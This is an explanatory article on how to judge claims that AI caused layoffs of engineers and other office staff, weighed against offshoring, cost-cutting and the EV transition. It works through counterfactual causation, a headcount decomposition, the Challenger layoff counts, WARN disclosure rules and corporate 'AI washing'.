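# Did AI Cause the Engineering Layoffs? How to Test the Claim Against Offshoring, Cost-Cutting and the EV Transition

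## What it means for AI to cause a layoff

Companies that cut engineers and other office staff often give artificial intelligence (AI) as a reason. It is hard to establish whether AI was the cause, because these companies are usually under several pressures at once. They may be moving work to a cheaper country, trimming a budget, or giving up the products their engineers worked on. Any of these can shrink an engineering department as much as AI could, so the size of the cut can't be used to identify the cause. The cause matters because an engineer whose job moved abroad has different prospects from one whose tasks a program now does, and a government that misreads the cause may choose the wrong remedy.

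Economists and journalists check claims that AI caused a layoff against employers' statements, payroll records, where the work is done, and what the AI systems on sale at the time could do. Carmakers get particular attention, partly because of a widely repeated claim that Ford replaced veteran engineers with AI.

General Motors (GM), Ford and Stellantis, the owner of Chrysler and Jeep, have together cut more than 20,000 US salaried jobs from their peaks this decade, according to The Next Web's *GM, Ford, and Stellantis have cut 20,000 white-collar jobs* (2026), which draws on a CNBC analysis. GM accounts for about 11,000, Ford for 5,300 and Stellantis for 4,000. The article's figure of a 19% fall compares each firm with its own peak year, and those years differ. The three firms' combined salaried workforce fell 13%, from about 102,000 in 2022 to 88,700 at the end of 2025.

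While Detroit's three automakers were cutting white-collar jobs, GM wound down its Cruise robotaxi business, all three lost money on electric vehicles, and Asian and European rivals put them under pressure. AI was involved in GM's most recent cuts. Toyota, which can buy much the same software, increased its US white-collar staff by about 31% between 2020 and 2025. Yet *Detroit Automakers Cut 20,000 White-Collar Jobs Due to AI-Driven Automation* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the entire fall in jobs directly to AI and automation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, does not present such entries as its official view.

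### How a job can disappear

Headcount can fall in ways that layoff statistics don't count. In a layoff, the employer dismisses workers because it no longer wants their positions filled. In a buyout, it pays workers to leave voluntarily. Attrition happens when workers resign or retire and the employer doesn't replace them. In a hiring freeze, the employer stops recruiting, so ordinary resignations become attrition.

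The main official count of US layoffs comes from a monthly survey of employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey Data Definitions* classifies every departure as a layoff or discharge, a quit, or an "other separation". Layoffs and discharges are departures that the employer initiates, including firings for misconduct, while retirements are other separations. An engineer who accepts a buyout would therefore normally count as a quit, or as an other separation if she retires, even if the company designed the buyout to eliminate her job. A hiring freeze produces no separations. It appears only as fewer hires and openings, and a vacancy is no longer counted once the employer stops actively recruiting for it from outside the company.

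Counts of job losses at carmakers can also leave out contract staff. Ford cut about 3,000 white-collar jobs in August 2022, and contract workers held 1,000 of them, according to Michigan Public's *Ford cutting 3,000 white-collar jobs, many in Michigan* (2022). The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts such workers at the firm that formally employs them, so their departure would not show up as a loss at the carmaker.

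Large US layoffs leave another record, the WARN notice. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989) requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or a mass layoff. Voluntary departures and retirements do not count towards either, and the rules do not cover sites abroad. A layoff normally counts as a mass layoff if, within 30 days at a single site, it removes at least 500 people, or at least 50 people who make up at least a third of the staff. A company could therefore dismiss 300 engineers from a campus of 1,000 without notice, as long as it did not shut a distinct unit there or make further cuts within 90 days that took the total over the threshold.

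A company can shrink considerably without layoffs if it doesn't replace people who quit. In an average month of 2025, about 2.0% of US employees quit, while employers laid off or discharged 1.1%. A firm that lost people to resignation at that rate and replaced none of them would be a fifth smaller in eleven months. Engineers probably quit less often than the average worker, so an engineering department would take longer to shrink by that much.

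AI can also reduce employment without any layoffs if firms hire fewer people. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers, priced at 70% of the human wage, compete with people for positions at firms that start with 250 positions in total. Introducing AI left 12.2 fewer people in work. With dismissals banned, it still left 5.0 fewer in work, because AI took openings that people would otherwise have filled. The price of AI is an assumption and the model is small, so the proportions do not carry over to any real labour market.

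### The rival causes

Offshoring means moving work to another country, either to the firm's own office there or to a supplier. It differs from outsourcing, which means moving work to another firm, at home or abroad. A carmaker that hands a software project to a contractor in the next town has outsourced it without offshoring it, and its own engineers may still lose their jobs.

Cost-cutting is a reduction in spending that management chooses for financial reasons, such as weak profits, earlier over-hiring or a wish to please shareholders. Profitable companies do it too. A February article in Fortune (2026) attributed cuts of 1,700 jobs at the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and 14,000 at Amazon to ordinary trimming of bureaucracy at growing firms.

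A sector shift is a change in what an industry makes, which removes the need for some skills and creates a need for others. The largest current example in Detroit is the EV transition, the car industry's move from combustion engines to battery-electric vehicles. Engine and gearbox specialists can lose their jobs when a company turns to batteries, and battery specialists can lose theirs when it cancels electric models, as has happened during the partial reversal of the transition in the United States.

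These causes differ in what happens to the work. After offshoring, people in another country do it. After a sector shift, nobody needs it done. After cost-cutting, the firm either drops some of the work or gives it to the remaining staff. If AI has replaced an engineer, the work is still needed and a machine does it. In practice, the causes overlap. Ford cut 3,000 jobs in 2022 to lower costs, and it wanted lower costs to pay for the move to battery vehicles, so an analyst could attribute the cuts to either cost-cutting or the EV transition.

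### The ways AI can be involved

The claim that AI caused a layoff can mean several things. The narrowest is AI replacement, in which a firm cuts a job because an AI system now does its tasks, and the firm would otherwise have kept the job. This definition excludes jobs that would have disappeared anyway, even if an AI system took over their tasks. It also excludes jobs cut because of AI when no AI system has taken over their tasks.

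Managers may cut staff because they expect AI to do the work soon. Their expectations have far exceeded results. *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (McKinsey, 2026) reports that 32% of respondents to McKinsey's annual survey in 2025 expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisations within a year, but only 14% of respondents in 2026 said it had. Even so, 39% of the 2026 respondents expected a reduction over the following year. In May, Fortune (2026) reported on a survey of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Of those who had piloted AI or autonomous technology, 80% reported workforce reductions, and the companies cut jobs whether or not the technology was producing returns. Some of that 80% would surely have cut staff anyway, so it would help to know how many firms without such pilots did so over the same period.

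Companies can also cut payroll to fund AI. *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes research on hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues found that announcements of AI-related job cuts rose along with announcements of AI investment. One reason he gives is that managers who have spent heavily on AI are under pressure to show a return, and cutting labour costs is a quick way to produce one. But some firms laid people off before they invested, to free capital. The correlation doesn't show which motive led to the cuts, and it could also arise if companies made both kinds of announcement because talking about AI was fashionable. An interviewee in CFO Brew's *'AI-related' layoffs may not be all they appear* describes many current layoffs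 as "resource reallocation", in which a company cuts one product area to fund another where it plans to use more AI. A company can do this without considering whether AI could do the work of the people it laid off.

A firm may instead replace workers who have one set of skills with workers who have another, as GM did when it laid off IT staff while recruiting for AI roles. People lose their jobs, but total headcount may hardly change. Finally, a firm may cite AI as the reason for cuts it made mainly on other grounds, a practice known as AI washing. The widely quoted counts of AI layoffs cannot separate AI washing from the other cases because they record the reasons employers give, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out.

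The questions "did AI cause this layoff?" and "does AI now do this work?" can have different answers. If a firm laid off an engineer to free up money for AI data centres, she would still have her job if AI did not exist. But a colleague working late may now do her work, or it may not be getting done.

### Would the job have gone anyway?

The claim that a firm would otherwise have kept a job is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on such claims in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), an event *e* that happened depends causally on another event *c* if *e* would not have occurred had *c* not occurred. For a layoff, the test is whether the engineers would still have lost their jobs if the company had lacked the AI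 system just before the decision but had otherwise been the same.

Suppose that falling sales lead a firm both to buy an AI tool and to dismiss engineers. An imagined history in which the firm doesn't buy the tool has to match the real one up to that decision, so sales still fall and the firm still dismisses the engineers. Lewis excluded the inference that without the purchase, sales must have been healthy and the firm would have kept its engineers. He called this backtracking. Falling sales are a confounder here, a second cause that moves together with the one under study and can be mistaken for it.

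Outsiders can rarely be certain what a management team would have done otherwise. Lewis later offered a version that allows for chance, in which *e* depends on *c* if the chance of *e* would have been much lower without *c*. Most real claims about AI and layoffs can only be of this weaker kind.

The definition fails when two causes are each enough on their own. Suppose a division of 1,000 engineers dismisses 200 of them in a year when its parent company cuts its budget by 20%. In the same year the division acquires an AI tool that could do 20% of its work, and its managers would have used the tool to dismiss 200 people even with a full budget. Neither the budget cut nor the tool passes the test, because either would have led to the dismissals without the other. Yet it is absurd to conclude that the dismissals had no cause, since with neither the cut nor the tool all 200 engineers would have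 stayed. Lewis calls such pairs redundant causes, a term that Gatto and Campbell (2010) borrow for epidemiology in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*.

When either of two causes would have been enough to produce a layoff, the order of events sometimes shows which one did. In a standard example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the empty space a moment later. Nearly everyone judges that Suzy broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her. By the same reasoning, if the finance department settled on the 200 dismissals in January and the tool went into service in June, the budget cut caused them, even if the company's press release attributes them to the tool. Dated internal documents are therefore better evidence than a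 comparison of year-end totals.

In 2000, Lewis proposed another test, which changes a cause slightly instead of removing it and looks for a matching change in the effect. If a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers advance, the major's order is the operative one, because the soldiers would have moved differently if the major had given a different order, but not if the sergeant had. In the division's case, if a 15% budget cut would have led the firm to dismiss 150 people instead of 200, and a change in the tool's capacity would not have affected the number, the budget was the operative cause. Critics object that the test is too generous, because it counts almost anything that alters the timing or manner of an event as one of its causes.

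Gatto and Campbell's main distinction, which follows the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins, is about timing. In an "etiologic" case, the disease would not have occurred when it did without the exposure. In an "excess" case, it would not have occurred at all by the end of the study without the exposure. Suppose the tool leads the division to dismiss its 200 engineers in March, and the budget cut would have removed the same 200 in December. A study that ends in June would count 200 jobs lost to AI, and one that ends the following January would count none. Both are correct for the period they cover. AI brought the loss forward by nine months, which harmed the engineers but does not show in the annual figures.

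This kind of redundancy grows with the number of causes, and it grows faster when the causes have a common origin. In one of Gatto and Campbell's examples, each component of two separate causes is present in 40% of people, and 6.4% of those exposed end up with both complete causes. If the two causes share a component, the figure is 16%. Carmakers fit the second pattern fairly well, because the same fall in profits can push a company to buy automation, cancel models and open a cheaper office abroad. A comparison that counts only the jobs that would have survived without AI will therefore understate AI's part in the layoffs, and the same method will understate the parts played by offshoring and cost-cutting.

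### Why "percentage due to AI" can have no single answer

We can calculate AI's share of a layoff by counting jobs if each job was lost for just one reason. If a firm closes a robotaxi unit with 100 engineers and separately uses AI to automate the work of 100 software testers, it makes sense to attribute half of the losses to AI. Counting doesn't work when several causes contributed to the loss of the same jobs.

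Epidemiologists have argued over this for decades in debates about the attributable fraction, the proportion of a disease that would disappear if one risk factor did. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, points out that fractions calculated for one factor at a time usually add up to more than 100%, because removing any one of several factors that work together would have prevented the same case. The same can be true of a layoff. If the division would not have dismissed anyone because of the tool alone, and could not have coped with the budget cut without the tool, then removing either the tool or the cut would have saved all 200 jobs.

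*Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) uses a method that makes the shares add up. The analyst removes the causes one at a time and credits each with the further reduction its removal brings. The order of removal changes the individual shares but not the total, so the analyst can average each share over all possible orders. The method gives the following results for the division.

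| | Tool and budget cut each enough alone | Both needed together |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs saved by removing AI only | 0 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Jobs saved by removing the budget cut only | 0 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Sum of the two shares | 0% | 200% |
| AI's share, averaged over both orders | 50% | 50% |

The averaged figure is the same in both columns, even though a ban on the tool would have prevented none of the layoffs in the left-hand column and all of them in the right-hand column. Averaging is a reasonable convention for dividing up a total, but a reader who sees "half of these cuts were due to AI" cannot tell how many would have happened without AI. The statistician Oscar Kempthorne, whom Levine follows, went further and argued that dividing up causation is meaningless when several factors together determine the result.

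Two of Levine's other warnings apply directly to layoffs. First, the fraction attributed to a cause rises as the definition of exposure widens, so an analyst who counts every restructuring that mentions AI will find a larger share than one who counts only jobs whose tasks a system has taken over. Second, the fraction means little until the analyst specifies the intervention. "Without AI" could mean that this one firm had not bought the tool, or that no firm had. If no firm had, the firm's rivals would not have lowered their costs, its investors would not be expecting AI savings, and it would have no data centres to pay for. There would probably be more engineering jobs in the second case than in the first, so anyone who reports a percentage should say which case they mean.

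### Splitting the fall into work, labour and location

There is a more modest calculation that does have a definite answer. It leaves motives aside and asks what changed in the way the firm gets its engineering done. A headcount decomposition splits the number of engineers employed at home, L, into three factors:

L = Y × a × s

Here Y is the amount of engineering work the firm does, a is the labour it uses per unit of work, and s is the share of that labour in its home country. For example, a US carmaker with 10 vehicle programmes, each needing 125 engineers, and 80% of its engineers in the United States has 10 × 125 × 0.80 = 1,000 US engineers.

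Suppose that some years later the firm runs 9 programmes, needs about 106 engineers for each, and keeps 64% of them in the United States. Y is now 0.90 of its starting value, a is 0.85 and s is 0.80. Multiplying these ratios gives 0.612, so 612 engineers remain and 388 have gone.

Dividing up the 388 by changing one factor at a time gives results that depend on the order, as with the attributable fractions. If a changes first it removes 150 engineers, and if it changes last it removes 108. Logarithms avoid this, because they turn a product into a sum:

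ln(L₁/L₀) = ln(Y₁/Y₀) + ln(a₁/a₀) + ln(s₁/s₀)

In the example, the terms are −0.105 for the amount of work (about 21% of the total, or about 83 jobs), −0.163 for labour per unit (about 33%, or about 128 jobs) and −0.223 for the home share (about 45%, or about 176 jobs). They add up to −0.491. Averaging over all six possible orders gives almost exactly the same numbers. The log form is still a convention, but it is convenient and treats a fall and an equal proportional recovery alike.

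Each cause tends to enter through a particular term, although the fit is loose.

| Cause | Term it mainly lowers | Other things that lower the same term |
|---|---|---|
| Sector shift, including the EV transition | Y | Lost sales, cancelled models |
| Offshoring | s | Faster growth at foreign sites, with no move of existing work |
| AI replacement | a | Longer hours, skipped checks, ordinary software |
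| Payroll money moved to AI spending | Y or a | Any other budget cut |
| Cost-cutting | Any of the three | All of the above |

Cost-cutting has no term of its own because it is a motive, and a firm can act on it by dropping projects, giving its staff more work or moving work somewhere cheaper. The effect of domestic outsourcing depends on what L covers. If L includes contractors who work on the firm's products, outsourcing leaves it unchanged. If L is the firm's own payroll, which is what company filings usually report, outsourcing lowers L, and the analyst must take care not to mistake the drop for a productivity gain.

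The most important term here, a, is also the most ambiguous. If 850 engineers now do what 1,000 did, an AI tool may be saving them time, or they may be working 47 hours a week instead of 40. Both produce a = 0.85. An analyst who has records of hours can split a into hours per unit of work divided by hours per engineer. AI lowers the hours a piece of work takes, while overwork raises the hours each engineer puts in. This split can mislead, because salaried engineers seldom log their evenings, and a team that skips a round of testing also spends fewer hours per unit, though a recall can add hours later.

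Time saved with AI also doesn't have to lower a. Gartner, which ran the survey of 350 executives, reports in *Forget Layoffs* that teams using AI save about five hours per person a week, but spend most of that time on tasks that add no value. Five hours is an eighth of a 40-hour week, so a would fall to about 0.88 if the firm turned all of it into output. Gartner also found that the productivity gains were no higher than those from other technologies. This is a consultancy's average, and such averages date quickly because AI is improving fast, but at any level of AI ability, saving engineers' time doesn't necessarily mean a firm needs fewer engineers.

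The division with the budget cut and the AI tool shows the limits of the decomposition. If the budget had been cut without the tool, the 800 remaining engineers would have finished fewer projects, lowering Y, or worked longer hours, lowering a. With the tool, they can do the division's previous amount of work in normal hours. Records of output and hours could therefore confirm that AI does the work of the 200 who left, which is half of the definition of AI replacement. Those records can't show whether the firm would otherwise have kept the 200, which requires evidence about the budget decision.

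The three terms also affect one another. Cheaper engineering can lead a firm to do more of it, because a model variant that was too expensive to develop becomes worth developing. If the cost of a unit of work falls in line with a, and each 1% fall in cost raises the amount of work by about ε% (the elasticity of demand), headcount changes in proportion to a raised to the power 1 − ε. With a at 0.85 and an elasticity of 0.5, the firm needs about 8% fewer engineers, a little over half the loss that the fall in a would cause by itself. At an elasticity of 1 it needs the same number as before, and at 1.5 it needs about 8% more. A rise in Y may therefore be an effect of AI, and an analyst estimating what the firm would look like without AI has to subtract that extra work.

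Extra work does not guarantee extra jobs for people, though, if AI can also fill the new positions. In the *Displacement Is Endogenous* simulation, firms grew from 250 positions to 312 after AI arrived. By the end, AI held about a third of the positions, and fewer people had jobs than in the same market without AI.

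## The reasons employers give and how they are counted

Most published figures for jobs lost to AI in the United States come from one private firm, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month it publishes a count of announced job cuts and the reasons employers gave for them. It has listed AI as a separate reason since 2023.

### How the Challenger count works

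Each month, the firm adds up the job cuts that US-based employers announce. It counts a job when the employer announces the plan, which may be long before anyone leaves. In November 2026, for instance, Procter & Gamble (P&G) said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives that plan as the example for consumer products, the industry with the most cuts that month.

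The firm then assigns each cut to an industry, a state and a reason. The state is where the layoff will happen or where the company has its headquarters, depending on what the announcement gives. Some of the people the firm counts will take early retirement or another paid exit, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics would not record as a layoff. The firm doesn't revise its published figures, according to O'Reilly's *Corporate Layoff Announcements*, a reference entry on the series, so a plan a company later abandons stays in the total.

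Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) sorts job cuts by the reason the employer gave. For 2025 it has 28 categories, including one for employers that gave no reason. The most relevant are below.

| Reason recorded | Announced cuts, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Actions by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) | 293,753 |
| Market or economic conditions | 253,206 |
| Closing of a store, unit or department | 191,480 |
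| Restructuring | 133,611 |
| Cost-cutting | 81,392 |
| Artificial intelligence | 54,836 |
| No reason provided | 21,918 |
| Technological update (possibly AI) | 20,219 |
| Expiry of the tax credit for electric vehicles | 7,648 |
| Outsourcing to another US company | 272 |
| Relocation abroad | 20 |

The 28 categories add up exactly to the year's total of 1,206,374, so each job is counted under only one reason. If a company blames both weak sales and new software for the same 500 cuts, someone has to choose one reason or divide the jobs between the two. Unlike the epidemiologists' fractions, these shares always add up to 100%, but only because the method allows no overlap.

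Some of the categories also describe what a company did without explaining why. A firm can restructure or close a department because of AI, a cheaper office abroad or a cancelled product. The figure for relocation abroad, 20 jobs in a year of 1.2 million cuts, shows how rarely US employers give offshoring as their reason and can't be a serious measure of offshoring itself. The AI total is uncertain too. Adding the "possibly AI" category would raise AI's share of the 2025 cuts from 4.5% to 6.2%.

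The count covers a small and unusual part of the labour market. At the 2025 rate of 1.1% of employees a month, US employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people monthly, mostly without an announcement that reaches the news. At that rate, the 692,510 cuts announced in the first eleven months of 2026 would equal less than 4% of all layoffs and discharges in the period, and the cuts attributed to AI less than 1%.

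Layoff announcements are of some help in predicting layoffs. Econbrowser's *Layoff Announcements* (2026) describes a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series improve forecasts of another beyond what the second series' own past provides. In quarterly data without the pandemic period, Challenger's announcements helped to predict layoffs in the official employer survey. Econbrowser therefore expected layoffs to rise going into 2026. Pantheon Macroeconomics (2025), a forecasting firm, had already warned that the relationship had weakened and that WARN notices were a better guide. In the week when Challenger reported a 71% jump in cuts for November 2026, new claims for unemployment benefit stood at 181,000, their lowest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). The test and the warning both concern the number of layoffs, not whether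 the reasons employers give are accurate.

### AI's share since 2025

In the first eleven months of 2025, employers attributed 54,694 of 1,170,821 announced job cuts to AI, or 4.7%, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). CPA Practice Advisor's *Companies Are Warming Up to Saying AI is the Reason* reports that 31,039 of the AI-attributed cuts, over half, came in October.

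In March 2026 AI became the most cited reason for job cuts, with 15,341 cuts, and it remained so through July, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2026). AI's share of all announced cuts reached 26% in April and 40% in May. After three months of lower numbers, cuts attributed to AI rose to 20,992 in November. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, puts that at more than 16 times October's number.

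| Period | Announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 4.7% |
| October 2025 | 153,074 | 31,039 | 20% |
| January 2026 | 108,435 | about 7,600 | 7% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| August–October 2026 | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

(The row for August to October comes from subtracting the other published totals.)

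AI's share of announced cuts rose from 4.7% to 21% between 2025 and 2026, but the number of cuts attributed to AI rose only 2.6-fold. The rest of the increase in share came from a 41% fall in total cuts. About two-thirds of that fall matches the disappearance of the DOGE cuts, the mass dismissals of federal staff and contractors in early 2025 and their knock-on effects. Without the DOGE cuts, AI's share in 2025 would have been 6.4%, so a headline that compares 4.7% with 21% exaggerates the rise, though it is still large.

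One or two announcements can also change a month's figure a lot. Announced cuts in Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later. In Illinois, home of the insurer Allstate, which also tied cuts to AI, they rose from 2,058 to 7,160. Consumer products makers and insurers together announced 22,518 cuts that month, slightly more than the whole AI total. These two companies therefore probably account for most of the AI figure, and much of it probably consists of jobs that P&G expects to cut over the next four years. Market and economic conditions were still the leading reason in November 2026, at about a third of all cuts.

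### Layoff notices and the New York checkbox

Companies file WARN notices with a government before many large layoffs. The notices are of limited use for checking the reasons companies give in public announcements, because federal rules don't normally require a company to explain why it is laying people off.

Since March 2025, New York has required employers filing a WARN notice to state, by ticking a box, whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Those who tick it must name the technology. The state's WARN law is stricter than the federal one. According to Gutstein and Uddin (2025) in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, it applies to private businesses with 50 or more full-time employees in the state and can cover a layoff of as few as 25 people.

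In the first year or so, more than 160 companies filed New York notices, and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation, according to The National Law Review. Employers announced 109,030 job cuts in New York in 2025. If they had cited AI as often as employers did nationally, they would have attributed about 5,000 of those cuts to it. The comparison is rough because Challenger records some cuts at a company's headquarters when the jobs are elsewhere, and those jobs would not need a New York notice.

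The empty boxes could mean that AI had no part in these layoffs and that the companies naming it in public were exaggerating, or that companies avoid ticking a box that could bring bad publicity or legal trouble. A true answer of zero across more than 160 companies is hard to believe, since the state's question covers ordinary automation as well as AI and requires only that the technology contributed. But the filings still weaken the claims of companies that credit AI when they talk to investors, because an executive who is confident that AI made jobs unnecessary has little reason to leave the box empty.

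Three states now have disclosure rules of this kind, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). California's governor signed Senate Bill 951 on September 30, 2026. The law requires additional disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. "Causes" is stricter than New York's "contributed". An employer that would have made the cuts anyway to meet a budget could reasonably say that AI didn't cause them, so California's notices may contain few admissions too.

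New York's legislature has also passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, even if they aren't laying anyone off (The Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). In late August, its sponsors were still pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

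Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report each quarter how many people they laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they left unfilled for the same reason. The bill went to committee, and the disclosure rules that employers must follow so far come from the states. The figure for unfilled positions would be valuable because neither the Challenger count nor WARN notices include jobs that a company never advertised.

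### The federal record that ended in 2013

Until 2013, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collected employers' reasons for layoffs through its Mass Layoff Statistics programme. The programme recorded a mass layoff when at least 50 people filed new claims for unemployment benefit against one employer within five weeks. If the layoff lasted more than 30 days, state officials contacted the employer and asked for the main economic reason. The possible answers included slack work, import competition, cost control, a discontinued product line, and automation or technological advances.

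From 2004 the officials also asked whether the employer had moved work elsewhere as part of the layoff. If so, they asked whether the work went to another of the company's sites or to a different company, and whether the new location was in the United States or abroad. In terms of the headcount decomposition, the answers showed whether a site had lost jobs because a smaller share of the work was being done in the United States.

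The programme missed small layoffs, and it also relied on what employers said. But it counted people who had lost their jobs, and its officials asked every employer the same questions in private after the layoffs. The Bureau ended it to meet that year's across-the-board federal budget cuts, more than nine years before ChatGPT appeared. Nothing has replaced its combined record of why employers made large layoffs and where the work went. Finding out whether a company replaced its staff with software or with cheaper staff abroad now requires combining separate sources.

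### Asking employers directly

Surveys can also reach companies that make no announcements. Every August since 2024, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has asked firms in New York and northern New Jersey whether they use AI and how they have changed their workforces as a result. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), a post on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports in the latest results that AI use had risen to 61% of service firms and 51% of manufacturers. Among firms using AI, 4% of service firms and no manufacturers said they had laid off workers because of it in the past six months.

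Among service firms that use AI, 10% reported AI layoffs in 2024 and 1% in 2025. The group of firms using AI has more than doubled, so these percentages are hard to compare across years. As a share of all service firms, about 2.5% reported AI layoffs in 2024, 0.4% in 2025 and 2.4% in 2026. These figures don't show a trend, and percentages this small can rest on a handful of firms, so a few different answers would change them noticeably.

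As in McKinsey's survey, employers' expectations have exceeded what they report doing. In 2025, 13% of service firms expected to make layoffs because of AI within six months, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers* (2025). A year later 4% reported any, although the later survey covered a different six months. The same article cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas survey in which 10% of executives said AI had reduced their need for workers. That question covers more than layoffs, because a firm that needs fewer workers can let them leave without laying anyone off.

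The New York Fed's 4% and Challenger's 21% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that announcements exaggerate AI's role fivefold. The 4% is a share of firms that use AI, most of which laid nobody off, and the 21% is a share of the jobs that employers plan to cut. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 firms lay people off, 24 of them because of AI. Those 24 are 2.4% of all the firms but 12% of the firms with layoffs, and if they are larger than the other 176, they could easily account for 21% of the lost jobs. The New York Fed gives every firm the same weight, whereas Challenger counts every job, so a few very large companies dominate its total.

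The New York Fed surveys one region, while technology companies, many of them in California, account for 26% of Challenger's cuts this year. The Fed asks about layoffs in the past six months, and Challenger includes plans for 2030. Investors also don't read the answers employers give the Fed. These differences could produce a gap even if every company were honest, so the gap alone doesn't prove AI washing. The survey is still evidence against AI layoffs being common among ordinary employers. At the typical service firm that uses AI, only 17% of workers use it, and over a third of such firms have retrained staff because of it.

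### Why a firm might overstate AI's part

The usual explanation for AI washing is that companies that have hired too many people or lost customers want investors to see their cuts as progress. The management professor Peter Cappelli told Fortune (2026) in January that companies often headline AI as the cause when the announcement itself says only that they expect AI to cover the work. He said these companies are "just hoping" that it will.

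Amazon's explanation for its layoffs changed. The company cut 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. The October memo to staff called AI the most transformative technology since the internet, according to Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*. Chief executive Andy Jassy first linked the cuts to AI and later blamed over-hiring and too many layers of management, as an interviewee in Quartz points out. Both explanations may be partly true, but a count that allows one reason per job can record only one of them.

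Some employers name AI as a reason for layoffs because they are spending money on it. In March the software company Atlassian announced 1,600 job cuts and presented them as a way to "self-fund" more spending on AI, according to a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times (2026). CFi.CN lists Atlassian among the technology companies that have announced large cuts because of AI. Atlassian's statement is candid and isn't AI washing, but it doesn't mean that AI does the work of the people who left.

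If executives cite AI to please investors, it hasn't worked reliably. The Financial Times looked at AI-related job cuts announced over the past year and found that fewer than half were followed by a rise in the share price the next day. Over the following 30 trading days, the companies' shares did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index, though a few, including Block's and Cisco's, rose sharply. These results can't isolate the effect of mentioning AI. Many of the companies were software makers whose shares had already fallen in an AI-driven sell-off, and the analysis compares them with an index rather than with similar companies that cut jobs without mentioning AI. Executives may also still cite AI in the hope of a gain like Block's.

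In a poll of 1,000 managers for the website Resume.org, 59% said they present layoffs as AI-driven because investors take that better than financial trouble, according to The Biggish. Only 9% said AI had fully replaced workers. This was an online poll for a job-search website, reported here second-hand, so it is weak evidence for any precise percentage.

Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, called the evidence for AI-driven job losses "patchy" in January, partly because national productivity growth had not accelerated as it should if AI were replacing large numbers of workers. This is a good argument against mass replacement but not against the Challenger figures. The 142,393 cuts attributed to AI this year equal about 0.1% of US employment, so even if AI replaced the worker in every case, national productivity would barely change.

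### Why a firm might understate it

AI is also an unpopular reason to give. In an August poll by CBS News and YouGov, 61% of US adults said AI would ultimately mean fewer economic opportunities for most people, and 21% expected more. *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (Axios, 2026), which reports the poll, describes how executives who used to boast about replacing staff became more careful. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that AI had helped cut customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". By the summer of 2026, Microsoft's head of personnel said AI was not replacing the 4,800 roles the company had just eliminated, though it was changing how people worked. Etsy said AI had not driven its 220 cuts but acknowledged that it was changing the skills the company needed, and a spokesperson told Axios that Etsy had chosen that framing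 deliberately.

Employers also have legal and labour-relations reasons not to blame AI. A company that blames AI for layoffs may have to say so in a state filing, and where a union contract requires notice or bargaining over new technology, blaming AI publicly can give the union grounds for a grievance.

These changes in tone line up with the Challenger figures. Companies had mostly avoided blaming AI until the autumn of 2025, according to CPA Practice Advisor, and became more open about it just as AI's share of announced cuts jumped. The share fell to 6% in the three months from August 2026, when executives were choosing their words more carefully. The series is lumpy, and a few big announcements could explain the pattern, but some of the movement probably reflects what companies were willing to say, since their use of AI did not collapse and then recover in November. Microsoft's 4,800 cuts,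 for example, would have counted toward the AI total if the company had attributed them to AI.

Those who think AI is under-reported can point to the empty boxes in New York and to the 133,611 "restructuring" cuts of 2025, some of which surely involved AI. They can also argue that layoff counts miss AI's effect on hiring. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, told the Financial Times that she doesn't find the big layoff announcements very credible. But she believes AI is enabling much of the decline in hiring, because companies can recruit less than usual when their staff get a little more done.

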